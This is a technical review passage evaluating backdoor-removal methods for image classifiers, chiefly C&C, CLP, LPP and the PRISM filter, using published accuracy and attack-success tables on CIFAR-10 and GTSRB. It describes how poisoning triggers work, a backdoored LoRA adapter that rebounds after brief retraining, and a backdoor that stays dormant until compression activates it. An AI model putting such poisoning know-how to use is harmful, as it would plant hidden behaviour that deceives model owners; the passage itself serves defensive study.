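In step 3, C&C multiplies the matching part of the core by

$$c_i = \begin{cases} \tau/\tilde\sigma_i & \text{if } \tilde\sigma_i > \tau,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This explanation follows the paper's verbal description rather than its printed formula. The formula has an extra factor $s$ and, taken literally, would multiply components with below-average singular values by a negative number, which Phan and colleagues can't have intended.

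The example below shows what happens to four components of an invented layer whose 128 singular values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It uses $\tau = 4$, as Phan and colleagues do, and a deletion cutoff of 0.4.

| Singular value | Normalised value | Multiplier | Value after weakening | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 2.67 | weakened |
| 3.5 | 5.0 | 0.80 | 2.80 | weakened |
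| 2.5 | 3.0 | 1 | 2.50 | unchanged |
| 0.3 | −1.4 | 1 | 0.30 | deleted |

The strongest component loses a third of its strength and ends up slightly weaker than the second. (The table shows one side of the layer. A part of the core that belongs to strong components on both sides is weakened twice.)

The owner sets the compression ratio according to what the device can hold, and C&C calculates the cutoff from that ratio. The cutoff applies to the original singular values, as is usual in low-rank compression, whereas the weakening step uses the normalised ones. This could distribute the deletions badly across layers, because batch normalisation divides out the overall size of a layer's weights. A layer with small weights may therefore matter as much as one with large weights, yet it will lose more components. CLP's score includes batch normalisation, but C&C factors only the convolution weights.

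### Why the backdoor should go first

A trigger has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to the true class. Phan and colleagues therefore expect triggered images to produce unusually strong activations, and they found this in the last convolutional layer of a backdoored network. They also found a few singular values far above the rest. They hypothesize that the components with these large values cause the strong activations, so weakening those components should affect triggered images much more than clean ones.

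A formula for a plain linear layer makes the argument more precise. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, work out how far a prediction's margin falls when components of the final layer are deleted. (The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others.) The same algebra covers weakening:

$$\text{margin lost} = \sum_i (1 - c_i)\,\sigma_i\,(d^\top u_i)(v_i^\top h),$$

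where $h$ is the input to the layer, $d$ is the direction that separates the two classes, and $c_i = 0$ means deletion. A component matters to a prediction if it is strong, if it separates the two classes, and if the input activates it.

Suppose a stop sign with a trigger activates the strongest component in the invented layer, and the last two factors multiply to 3. The component then adds 4 × 3 = 12 points to "priority road". The other components together add only 9 more points to "stop" than to "priority road", so the attack succeeds. C&C removes the backdoor by weakening the strongest component, without deleting anything. That component then adds only 8 points, so the network classifies the sign correctly. For a clean sign that barely activates the component, with a product of 0.1, the contribution falls by only 0.13 points.

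But a large singular value often marks a feature that the network uses heavily on clean images, which is why ordinary compression keeps the large ones. Suppose the correct class for a clean image gets 4 points from the strongest component and has 3 points against it. If weakening that component reduces the 4 points to 2.67, the network misclassifies the image. The argument works only if triggers rely on the strongest components more than clean images do, which has to be tested.

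Phan and colleagues tested this hypothesis on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a WaNet backdoor. As they lowered $\tau$, the activations on triggered images shrank towards those on clean images, which hardly changed. ASR fell steadily, and clean accuracy mostly held but dropped somewhat when they pushed ASR very low. These results support the hypothesis, but only for one network and one attack.

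*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests repairs on a different kind of model: backdoored LoRA adapters, small low-rank matrices that adapt a large model to a new task. Removing the strongest singular component reduced ASR to 0%. Removing a single coordinate of the adapter left ASR at 49.2% when the coordinate was chosen by Fine-Pruning's rule and at 28.7% when it was chosen by a rule like ANP's. These results give some support to C&C's assumption, since the backdoor was spread over several coordinates but concentrated in one component.

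In a "few-shot reactivation" test, however, the attack success rate rebounded to between 91.7% and 100% for every method that left part of the adapter in place. C&C leaves its weakened components in the model, so later training might strengthen them again. Phan and colleagues do not report testing this.

None of this explains why the deletion step would remove a backdoor. If the backdoor sits in the strongest components, deleting the weakest ones leaves it intact. Compression can even help an attacker. Evans and Tanner show that a backdoor can stay inactive in a full model and become active when the owner compresses the model to low rank.

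Phan and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about C&C and applies its weakening step after each round of training, so that the backdoor does not depend on the strongest components. ASR after repair stayed below 4% for all four attacks. But this attacker prepares only for the weakening step, so the test doesn't cover a backdoor that deletion activates.

### The claim about pruning 10% of neurons

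Phan and colleagues justify their approach partly by the limits of earlier pruning methods. They write that the accuracy of these methods "will significantly drop even if only pruning 10% of neurons", and cite the papers on CLP, ANP and adversarial weight masking.

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, so 10% is about 480. If CLP's scores were normally distributed, removing 10% of the channels would require a threshold of about 1.3 standard deviations, well below the 3 to 4 that Zheng and colleagues recommend. Zheng and colleagues find that accuracy falls at low thresholds, so the claim is plausible for CLP, but they plot accuracy against the threshold rather than the share of neurons removed. The claim is also a weak objection for an owner who only wants to remove the backdoor, because CLP doesn't need to prune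 that much.

Phan and colleagues' own evidence is for a much larger cut. They used ANP and CLP to halve the number of parameters in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which means deleting about 29% of the channels in every layer if channels are pruned evenly. Accuracy fell to between 10% and 23% with ANP and to between 10% and 14% with CLP, where guessing would score 10%. Unlike C&C, neither method retrains the network afterwards. The test shows that ANP and CLP are bad at compression, which they were not designed for, but it doesn't show what happens with a 10% cut.

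### The original experiments

Phan and colleagues tested C&C on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They used ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, and poisoned 10% of the training data. The six attacks were BadNets, Blended, InputAware, WaNet, Trojan and a clean-label attack. Most aimed at a single target class. They also ran some in an "all-to-all" version, which aims to have a triggered image labeled as the next class on the list.

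The C&C paper reports compression ratios from 2 to 4, all with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The accuracy and ASR figures below are averages calculated from the published results for the eight attack settings in that test.

| Model | Parameters | Inference time | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 11.17 million | 0.201 ms | 93.8% | 95.5% |
| C&C, 2× | 5.58 million | 0.143 ms | 92.3% | 2.8% |
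| C&C, 3× | 3.72 million | 0.125 ms | 91.9% | 2.4% |
| C&C, 4× | 2.78 million | 0.110 ms | 91.2% | 2.1% |

The smallest model has a quarter of the parameters and runs 1.83 times as fast. It loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy on average, compared with 1.5 points at a compression ratio of 2. The largest single loss was 4.3 points, against the Blended attack at a ratio of 4.

The main comparison across datasets also used ResNet-18, and for this one the paper gives no compression ratio.

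| Dataset and attacks | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six single-target | 93.74% | 91.82% | 99.42% | 2.18% |
| CIFAR-10, four all-to-all | 93.76% | 92.45% | 91.92% | 1.64% |
| CIFAR-100, four mixed | 70.05% | 67.06% | 79.29% | 3.55% |
| GTSRB, four mixed | 98.40% | 97.89% | 97.10% | 2.22% |

On GTSRB, clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.51 points, or about 64 test images. Nearly all of the loss came from all-to-all BadNets, where accuracy fell by 2.65 points, or about 335 images. Accuracy barely changed for the two InputAware attacks and rose by half a point for ordinary BadNets. The ordinary BadNets model started at 97.17%, lower than the others, so the backdoor may have been activating on some clean signs before the repair.

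Results on the other three architectures were similar. On GTSRB, average accuracy rose by 0.2 points against BadNets and fell by 0.3 against InputAware. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 1.3 points against BadNets and 0.9 against InputAware.

The evidence that C&C is more accurate than rival methods is weaker. Phan and colleagues claim at least 2% higher accuracy than the methods that use clean data, but in their CIFAR-10 results, Neural Attention Distillation averages 91.43% on the single-target attacks, only 0.39 points below C&C.

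CLP and ANP also do worse here than in the papers that introduced them. CLP loses 4.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.67 in Zheng and colleagues' experiments, and ANP loses 3.2, compared with 1.47 in Wu and Wang's. Differences in the attacks and training settings may explain part of this. In the architecture test, CLP's CIFAR-10 figures for BadNets are identical for ResNet-34 and MobileNet-V2, and its InputAware figures are identical for ResNet-34 and VGG-19. These look like copying errors that don't affect C&C's numbers, but C&C's lead over CLP may be smaller than it appears.

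### What fine-tuning restores

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that weakening and deleting components can lower clean accuracy. To counter this, they fine-tune the model on 5,120 synthetic images instead of real data. They start with random images and adjust them until the mean and standard deviation in each layer match the values stored in the model's batch-normalisation layers, and the compressed model assigns each image its intended label.

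The original model then acts as a teacher, because it still has the highest clean accuracy. It also still has the backdoor, so copying it everywhere would bring the backdoor back. Phan and colleagues therefore add a small adversarial change to each synthetic image $x$, chosen to cause a misclassification, and call on the repaired model to disagree with the teacher on the changed image $x'$. With $F_b$ for the backdoored model and $F_r$ for the repaired one, fine-tuning minimises

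$$\|F_b(x) - F_r(x)\|_2^2 - \gamma\,\|F_b(x') - F_r(x')\|_2^2,$$

with $\gamma = 1$. The changed images can stand in for triggered ones because, in a test with WaNet, the model assigned most of them to the attacker's target class.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 with four attacks separates the effects of weakening and fine-tuning. These are averages calculated from the published results.

| Steps applied | Clean accuracy | ASR |
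|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 99.1% |
| Weakening only | 90.3% | 7.4% |
| Fine-tuning only | 93.8% | 90.1% |
| Full C&C | 91.9% | 2.5% |

Weakening accounts for most of the repair and lowers accuracy by 3.6 points. Fine-tuning recovers 1.6 of those points and lowers ASR further, but it can't remove the backdoor on its own. The accuracy recovered varies widely by attack, at 3.4 points against WaNet but only 0.3 against BadNets.

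The ablation doesn't isolate the deletion step, but the other results give a rough idea of how much it lowers clean accuracy. On the eight attack settings in the compression test, C&C's main results average 92.2% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 92.3% at a compression ratio of 2. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from weakening strong components. Deleting weak ones lowers accuracy noticeably only at higher ratios.

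That may not carry over to a task with finer distinctions. Suppose a network separates a 30 km/h sign from an 80 km/h sign by a margin of 0.5, and part of that margin comes from the weak component in the invented layer, with a singular value of 0.3. If the other two factors in the margin formula multiply to 2, deleting the component lowers the margin by 0.6 and the network misreads the sign. The network would still recognize a stop sign with a margin of 5 after the same loss. Rare classes could also be at risk, because they contribute few training examples and the components they depend on may stay small.

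Fine-tuning is poorly suited to repairing this kind of damage. C&C updates only the batch-normalisation layers, so it can rebalance the remaining components but can't recreate a deleted one. The synthetic images also depend on the compressed model. If that model no longer separates a 3 from an 8, its images of the two signs may not differ in the digit, in which case training against the teacher would not correct the confusion.

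The published accuracy figures give mixed evidence on whether compression harms fine distinctions first. C&C lowered accuracy by 3.0 points on CIFAR-100, more than on CIFAR-10, which fits that idea. But it lowered accuracy by only half a point on GTSRB, even though many of the speed-limit signs look similar. Phan and colleagues report compression ratios only for CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally large, so their experiments do not measure how much accuracy a traffic-sign model would lose if it were shrunk to a quarter of its size.

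## CLP and C&C tested on general images and traffic signs

On GTSRB, Phan and colleagues measured a clean accuracy loss of half a point for C&C, while Xu and colleagues measured a loss of 16.2 points. The study by Xu and colleagues, which appeared in January 2026 and was revised in June, tests CLP, LPP and C&C against the same eleven attacks on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so it bears directly on the task gap between general images and traffic signs. But its tests on the two datasets differed in more than the task, and its main purpose was to promote a rival method.

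### Results on CIFAR-10

The defender in this study has the finished model but none of its training data. The model is PreActResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution instead of after it. For the CIFAR-10 tests, Xu and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 50% for clean-label attacks and 5% for the others. They took the settings for the compared methods from BackdoorBench or the methods' official code. They counted a defence as successful if it left ASR below 15%.

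BadNets and Blend add a fixed trigger to every picture. WaNet warps the picture, BPP reduces its range of colours, and IAB (the InputAware attack from the C&C tests) and SSBA generate a different trigger for each picture. CTRL, SIG and LC are clean-label attacks. FLIP and GCB are clean-image attacks, which poison the training set without altering any pictures. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, in per cent.

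| Attack | No repair | CLP | LPP | C&C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 92.3 / 87.9 | 90.7 / 12.4 | 90.7 / 3.3 | 90.3 / 9.5 |
| Blend | 93.6 / 99.4 | 90.3 / 76.3 | 83.9 / 15.9 | 84.7 / 50.7 |
| WaNet | 91.1 / 94.1 | 89.1 / 2.0 | 89.0 / 43.3 | 91.1 / 94.0 |
| BPP | 91.5 / 99.4 | 91.2 / 1.7 | 91.3 / 1.9 | 90.4 / 86.1 |
| IAB | 91.5 / 95.0 | 91.1 / 4.5 | 90.5 / 2.9 | 86.0 / 25.4 |
| SSBA | 93.0 / 97.3 | 90.7 / 42.8 | 90.5 / 29.4 | 84.0 / 13.0 |
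| CTRL | 93.6 / 95.9 | 91.7 / 0.9 | 92.7 / 36.1 | 93.1 / 95.3 |
| SIG | 93.6 / 93.9 | 90.3 / 93.5 | 92.4 / 93.2 | 85.7 / 34.6 |
| LC | 93.4 / 98.4 | 87.4 / 18.4 | 89.4 / 12.2 | 85.4 / 30.9 |
| FLIP | 89.9 / 99.2 | 89.1 / 28.5 | 82.2 / 9.6 | 87.3 / 69.1 |
| GCB | 88.6 / 100 | 89.1 / 100 | 90.2 / 69.4 | 86.9 / 100 |
| Average | 92.0 / 96.4 | 90.1 / 34.6 | 89.3 / 28.8 | 87.7 / 55.3 |

C&C reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points on average, more than CLP (1.9) or LPP (2.7). By the 15% standard, CLP and LPP each succeeded against five attacks and C&C against two.

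C&C's accuracy losses ranged from 0 to 9 points. Against SSBA, accuracy fell from 93.0% to 84.0%. Against WaNet, accuracy didn't fall, but ASR barely did either, going from 94.1% to 94.0%. Several results like this bring C&C's average loss down to 4.3 points. For the six attacks where C&C cut ASR by more than 40 points, accuracy fell by an average of 6.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for the other five. An owner whose backdoor C&C can weaken should therefore expect to lose more than the overall average.

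CLP shows no such pattern. It lost an average of 1.2 points against the five attacks it stopped and 2.5 points against the six it didn't. Its largest loss, 6.0 points, was against LC, the clean-label attack for which Zheng and colleagues had found the narrowest range of workable thresholds.

### Results on traffic signs

The GTSRB results for CLP, LPP and C&C are in an appendix and cover only a 1% poisoning rate. The target class was the 20 km/h speed limit in every attack.

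| Attack | No repair | CLP | LPP | C&C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.5 / 91.4 | 97.1 / 16.7 | 96.8 / 0.4 | 88.0 / 5.1 |
| Blend | 98.4 / 93.4 | 95.1 / 16.1 | 98.4 / 42.4 | 86.8 / 23.0 |
| WaNet | 98.6 / 70.7 | 89.8 / 47.8 | 93.5 / 11.3 | 95.4 / 49.5 |
| BPP | 98.4 / 75.3 | 97.6 / 0.2 | 98.2 / 0.0 | 95.3 / 2.0 |
| IAB | 98.3 / 67.3 | 94.8 / 1.2 | 97.3 / 3.4 | 88.9 / 15.2 |
| SSBA | 98.3 / 95.8 | 94.8 / 62.8 | 94.5 / 68.5 | 79.5 / 88.6 |
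| CTRL | 98.4 / 79.5 | 95.2 / 6.0 | 93.2 / 0.0 | 60.0 / 1.5 |
| SIG | 98.4 / 78.2 | 87.9 / 45.7 | 97.8 / 40.4 | 78.2 / 16.9 |
| LC | 98.4 / 80.5 | 95.2 / 1.5 | 98.3 / 1.0 | 86.5 / 0.6 |
| FLIP | 95.6 / 38.8 | 86.3 / 0.7 | 95.0 / 2.2 | 64.4 / 9.5 |
| GCB | 97.3 / 98.6 | 94.8 / 90.9 | 89.3 / 55.1 | 77.1 / 98.8 |
| Average | 98.0 / 79.0 | 93.5 / 26.3 | 95.7 / 20.4 | 81.8 / 28.2 |

CLP lost 4.5 points on average, more than twice its loss on CIFAR-10, and C&C lost 16.2. On the full GTSRB test set, these losses would mean about 570 more mistakes with CLP and about 2,050 with C&C. LPP lost 2.4 points, slightly less than on CIFAR-10.

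CLP lost between 8.8 and 10.5 points against three attacks (SIG, FLIP and WaNet), but these account for only part of the increase, because its median loss also rose, from 1.9 points to 3.3. C&C lost more on signs than on CIFAR-10 against all eleven attacks, with the largest losses against CTRL (38.4 points) and FLIP (31.2 points).

C&C lost more accuracy on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10 partly because it removed more backdoors there, and removing a backdoor reduces accuracy. Against CTRL, for example, it lost half a point on CIFAR-10 and left the backdoor working, whereas on GTSRB it lost 38.4 points and removed the backdoor. A fairer comparison uses only the five attacks where C&C cut ASR by more than 40 points on both datasets (BadNets, Blend, IAB, SIG and LC). On those attacks, its average accuracy loss roughly doubled, from 6.5 points on CIFAR-10 to 12.7 on GTSRB, whereas its average loss across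 all attacks nearly quadrupled.

C&C also sometimes reduced accuracy substantially while leaving the backdoor working. It lost 18.8 points of accuracy against SSBA and 20.2 against GCB, and ASR remained at 88.6% and 98.8%, respectively.

### What "domain gap" means here

Xu and colleagues write in the appendix that CLP and C&C often damage clean accuracy "significantly due to the domain gap". In the main text, they use the same phrase to mean that general vision-language models do worse on specialised tasks than classifiers trained for those tasks. A vision-language model learns from pictures paired with text, so it can match a picture to the name of a class it was never trained to recognise. CLIP, which they use in most of their tests, classifies 25.1% of GTSRB signs correctly without further training, compared with 97.8% for a trained sign classifier. Another table in the study lists CLIP's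 accuracy as 32.6%, still far below the trained classifier's.

A domain gap in that sense can't explain the losses of CLP and C&C, because neither method contains a vision-language model. An auxiliary-data gap can't explain them either, because both methods are data-free. The tests also involve no deployment shift, since they add no signs from another country or season.

The task gap is the only one of these meanings that fits. On this reading, CLP and C&C rest on assumptions and settings that work better on general images than on traffic signs. Xu and colleagues may have meant this, but they don't define the term that way, and they ran no experiment that changed only the task. Their results show that CLP and C&C lost more accuracy in the GTSRB tests, but the cause they give is a conjecture.

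### PRISM and its own loss on signs

The gap that Xu and colleagues do define matters for PRISM, their own method. PRISM isn't a repair. It leaves the backdoored classifier as it is and uses a vision-language model to check each prediction:

1. The classifier and the vision-language model both process the incoming picture.
2. The vision-language model scores every class. It compares the picture with the class name and with a running average of earlier pictures that PRISM accepted as members of that class.
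3. PRISM calculates how well these scores support the classifier's answer.
4. If the support is unusually weak for that class, PRISM replaces the answer with the vision-language model's own choice.

If $a_c$ is the vision-language model's score for class $c$ and $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer, the support is

$$\Delta = \exp\Big(a_{\hat y} - \max_{c \neq \hat y} a_c\Big).$$

A value above 1 means that both models prefer the same class. PRISM accepts the answer if $\Delta$ exceeds the threshold

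$$t = m + \left(-2 + \tfrac{g}{2}\right) d,$$

where $m$, $d$ and $g$ are the mean, standard deviation and skewness (lopsidedness) of $\Delta$ for that class so far. PRISM updates these statistics only with pictures it has accepted, which makes it harder for a stream of triggered pictures to distort them.

Suppose that for "priority road" the mean is 1.0, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the skewness is zero, so the threshold is 0.8. If the classifier labels a stop sign with a yellow square on it as "priority road", but the vision-language model scores "stop" 0.3 higher, then $\Delta = e^{-0.3} = 0.74$ and PRISM changes the label to "stop". If the classifier correctly labels a snowy priority-road sign and the vision-language model scores another class only 0.1 higher, $\Delta$ is 0.90 and PRISM keeps the correct label. A vision-language model that is often wrong about signs can still be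 useful, because PRISM changes the classifier's label only when the two models disagree unusually strongly.

On CIFAR-10, PRISM reduced the average ASR to 0.8% and raised clean accuracy by 1.2 points. All eleven of its CIFAR-10 ASR figures are multiples of 1.1%, which suggests that each was measured on only about 90 triggered images. If so, the true rate could be 2% or 3% even where the reported rate is 0.0%.

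On GTSRB, PRISM reduced ASR to 3.6% but lost 4.7 points of clean accuracy, slightly more than CLP. CLP's accuracy averaged 93.5% and PRISM's 93.4%, yet Xu and colleagues describe CLP's loss as significant damage and PRISM's accuracy as high. Refine, which learns to transform the inputs, lost only 0.4 points and brought ASR below 2% against nine of the eleven attacks, although Xu and colleagues write that no rival kept accuracy high and ASR low on signs. Refine failed against FLIP and GCB, and Xu and colleagues designed GCB themselves.

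PRISM's loss on GTSRB varied between about 3 and 6 points across experiments. In a separate table, it was 4.5 points at 1% poisoning, 3.9 at 5% and 3.0 at 10%. (The two figures for 1% differ because the tables give different initial accuracies for the BPP model.) The loss shrank at higher poisoning rates because the undefended classifier's accuracy fell faster (from about 98% to about 95.6%) than PRISM's (from 93.4% to 92.6%). In a further set of runs at 1%, the loss was 5.6 points.

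There is good evidence that the vision-language model's weakness on signs causes this loss. PRISM rejected the classifier's answer for 6.8% of the clean signs it had identified correctly, enough to account for the whole loss. On CIFAR-10 it rejected nearly as many correct answers, 5.8%, but CLIP alone scores 86.7% there and presumably corrected more mistakes than it introduced. When Xu and colleagues removed the running averages, which adapt PRISM to the appearance of the signs in its input, the loss on GTSRB grew from 5.6 points to 13.6. They report no comparable experiment for CLP or C&C.

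### Other explanations for the larger losses

CLP's threshold $u$ may not have suited the sign models, since Zheng and colleagues recommend values only for general images. For FLIP, ASR was 0.7% and accuracy fell by 9.3 points, which suggests the threshold was too low. A higher $u$ might have preserved some accuracy.

Against SIG and WaNet, CLP lost 10.5 and 8.8 points of accuracy but left ASR at 45.7% and 47.8%. A higher $u$ would have kept some useful channels, but it would probably have strengthened the backdoor too. In these models, CLP seems to have scored useful channels as more suspicious than some backdoor channels, and no threshold can correct that. Running CLP with many values of $u$ on both datasets and comparing the accuracy losses at the same ASR would separate the effect of a poorly chosen threshold from that of a poor ranking, but Xu and colleagues report only one result per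 attack.

Class imbalance is another possible explanation, but damage to a rare class has little effect on average accuracy. The largest class in GTSRB has 12.5 times as many images as the smallest, while CIFAR-10's classes are equal in size. Both methods could plausibly damage rare classes first. The rarest class, the 20 km/h sign, makes up 0.54% of the training set, so if a repaired model misclassified every one of these signs, accuracy would fall by about half a percentage point.

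CLP's average loss of 4.5 points is small enough to come mostly from rare signs, but C&C's largest loss, 38.4 points, must include errors on more common signs, because the 16 smallest of the 43 classes can contain at most 16/43, or 37%, of the test images. Xu and colleagues tested five target classes that each made up between 0.54% and 5.73% of the training data, and found no trend in ASR. But they did this only for PRISM, and changing the attacker's target doesn't change the dataset's imbalance.

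CLP may also have deleted sensitive channels that distinguish the digits on speed-limit signs. Pruning by sensitivity doesn't seem to make this unavoidable, since LPP also prunes that way and lost no more accuracy on signs than on CIFAR-10. CLP's larger loss may come from its particular score or threshold. Average accuracy can't settle the question because it doesn't show which signs the repaired models confused.

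Five of the other methods in the comparison screen, clean or transform the inputs instead of changing the model's weights. All five lost less accuracy on the traffic signs in GTSRB than on the general images in CIFAR-10. ScaleUp, which checks whether a prediction changes when the image's pixel values are scaled, lost 8.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.7 on GTSRB.

The poisoning rate also differed, at 5% for most attacks on CIFAR-10 and 1% on GTSRB. If less poisoning makes the trigger channel's score less extreme, the pruning threshold would fall and CLP would delete more clean channels.

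Zheng and colleagues tested CLP at different poisoning rates, but their table seems to have the labels for 1% and 10% swapped. The row labelled 1% repeats their main results, which used 10%, and their description of the clean-label result at 1% matches the row labelled 10%. If the labels are switched back, CLP's average loss fell from 1.52 points at 5% poisoning to 1.17 at 1%, so the poisoning rate probably doesn't explain the extra 2.6 points that CLP lost on signs. This check is rough and covers only five attacks, and there is no equivalent for C&C.

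### How the figures compare with the original papers

CLP and C&C both did worse in this study than in the papers that introduced them, even on CIFAR-10. The newer attacks are only part of the reason. The averages below cover only the five attacks that Zheng and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-10: BadNets, Blend, WaNet, IAB and the clean-label attack LC.

| Study | Clean accuracy lost by CLP | ASR after CLP |
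|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 0.7 points | 3.3% |
| Xu and colleagues | 2.7 points | 22.7% |

The results for Blend differ most. CLP reduced its ASR to 1.9% in the original tests but only to 76.3% in the later ones. The studies used different poisoning rates and networks. The network could matter because PreActResNet18 has a shortcut connection that joins the signal between every second convolution and the next normalisation. CLP's score treats these two steps as one layer, so it may describe those layers less accurately.

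C&C's result against WaNet on CIFAR-10 is harder to accept, because Phan and colleagues used the same attack and dataset to show that weakening the strongest components lowers ASR. In the later study, C&C left accuracy unchanged to one decimal place and ASR within 0.1 points of its original value, which suggests that the repair barely changed the model. A threshold set too high for this network or a mistake in running the method could explain this.

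The disagreement is largest on traffic signs. For BadNets on GTSRB, Phan and colleagues found that C&C raised accuracy by half a point, while Xu and colleagues found a loss of 10.5 points. For the IAB attack, Phan and colleagues found almost no change, while Xu and colleagues found a loss of 9.4 points. Stronger compression in the later tests may be part of the reason. Both teams also had an interest in the outcome, since Phan and colleagues invented C&C and Xu and colleagues invented a competing method.

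These differences between studies are as large as the effect that the task gap is supposed to explain. C&C's average loss on GTSRB differs by 15.7 points between the two papers, while within the later study its loss differs by 11.9 points between GTSRB and CIFAR-10. CLP lost 4.5 points on signs, almost the same as the 4.4 points that Phan and colleagues measured for it on CIFAR-10, where there is no task gap. Published losses for C&C on the same set of signs range from half a point to 16 points, so an owner would do better to test the repaired classifier on a few hundred labelled signs than to rely on either figure.

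## Losses that average accuracy hides

In the GTSRB tests, average accuracy could not show which signs the models recognized less accurately after CLP and C&C. It can also hide a loss completely, because a repaired model's average may rise even when its accuracy on one class has fallen by 25 points.

Hsieh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) report an extreme case in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks using Activation-Guided Model Editing*. Their method runs a few images through the model, with the trigger added if the defender knows it, and uses the resulting activations to rescale the weights of the later layers. With a known trigger, it cut ASR on CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to zero. Overall accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.5%, but accuracy on clean images of the target class fell to zero.

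A model that never predicts the target class has an ASR of zero by definition, so a repair can achieve a perfect ASR by destroying the model's ability to recognize that class. With ten classes, the loss is still visible in average accuracy, but it might not be on GTSRB, where the rarest sign accounts for only about half a point. Hsieh and colleagues added a short round of fine-tuning to recover the target class. On CIFAR-10, this raised target-class accuracy to 42%, but ASR rose to 9.8% and overall accuracy fell further, to 59.9%.

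In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how often well-known repair methods cause such uneven losses, and whether the losses always fall on the target class.

### A loss for each class

Let $A_c$ be the model's accuracy on clean images of class $c$. The change in that class is

$$R_c = A_c^{\text{after}} - A_c^{\text{before}},$$

and the preservation loss is the size of the drop, if there is one:

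$$D_c = \max(0,\, -R_c).$$

A class that improves has a preservation loss of zero. If class $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the test images, the change in ordinary clean accuracy is the weighted sum

$$\Delta A = \sum_c w_c R_c.$$

This sum can hide a loss in two ways. The first is dilution. In the invented two-sign network, pruning the yellow neuron lowered accuracy by 20 points on priority-road signs and did not change it on stop signs, so the average fell by 10 points. With 43 equal classes, the same 20-point loss on one sign lowers the average by 20/43, or 0.47 points. If the sign is as rare as the 20 km/h limit, the average falls by only about 0.1 points.

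Gains in other classes can also hide a loss. If one class loses 20 points and another equally common class gains 20, the average doesn't change. An improvement of just under half a point in each of the other 42 classes has the same effect.

Song and colleagues therefore add two numbers to the usual pair. The worst-class loss is the largest single drop:

$$D_{\max} = \max_c D_c.$$

The tail loss is the average drop among the classes that lost most. Rank the losses from largest to smallest as $D_{(1)}, D_{(2)}, \dots$, let $m$ be the number of classes in the tail, and let $k$ be $m$ rounded down. Song and colleagues define the tail loss through a minimisation, which works out to

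$$D_{\text{tail}} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{(i)} + (m-k)\,D_{(k+1)}\right).$$

Tail loss is the average accuracy loss over the worst-hit fifth of the classes, or two classes on CIFAR-10 and 20 on CIFAR-100. GTSRB has 43 classes, and a fifth of 43 is 8.6, so the average counts the eight worst classes in full and the ninth at a weight of 0.6. If one GTSRB class loses 20 points and the others lose none, the worst-class loss is 20 points but the tail loss is only 2.3.

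Worst-class loss and tail loss measure different things. Suppose one repair of a ten-class model lowers accuracy by 30 points in one class and leaves the others unchanged, while another lowers it by 30 points in one class and 28 in a second. Both repairs have a worst-class loss of 30, but their tail losses are 15 and 29.

### What the experiments found

The main experiments covered six repair methods: plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), ANP, I-BAU and D3. They did not include CLP or C&C. I-BAU finds input changes that fool the model and trains it to resist them, and D3 pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. All six methods use clean images, so the results don't apply directly to data-free repair.

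Song and colleagues trained one backdoored model for each combination of dataset and attack (BadNets, WaNet and Input-Aware). They repaired each model three times with every method, drawing a new random 5% of the training set as clean data each time. Each repair produced seven to nine candidate models, for example at different pruning fractions or after different numbers of training rounds. Among the candidates with an attack success rate of 10% or less, they chose the one with the highest overall accuracy before looking at its accuracy on each class.

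A real defender couldn't make this selection, because it requires the trigger. The selection also favours the repairs on the usual measure, because each one is compared at its best average accuracy.

The figures below are averages over the 16 combinations of attack and method on each dataset, calculated from the published results. (Fine-tuning and NAD never brought ASR low enough against Input-Aware, which is why there are 16 and not 18.)

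| Dataset | Change in average accuracy | Tail loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −0.6 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| GTSRB | +0.6 | 3.5 | 12.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | −1.7 | 11.3 | 22.3 |

Repair lowers average accuracy less on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, but the worst-class loss is larger on traffic signs. The tail loss on signs is small, so most of the accuracy loss there falls on very few classes.

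The last column calls for some caution, because the largest of many noisy numbers tends to be large. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, compared with 1,000 for CIFAR-10, so its per-class results are noisier, and its worst class is picked from 100 classes instead of ten. Part of the difference between the datasets would therefore appear even if repair did equal damage on all of them. Chance can't explain the biggest losses, though. On CIFAR-100 with a BadNets backdoor, ANP lowered average accuracy by 1.91 points, but the worst-hit class lost 52 points.

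D3's repair of the Input-Aware model on CIFAR-100 is the clearest case of gains in some classes hiding losses in others. ASR fell to 0.05% and average accuracy rose by 0.72 points, which is close to a perfect repair by the usual standards. But the worst class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of the three repetitions. The 20 worst-hit classes lost an average of 11.13 points (the tail loss), which lowered overall accuracy by about 2.2 points. The other 80 classes must therefore have gained about 3.7 points on average.

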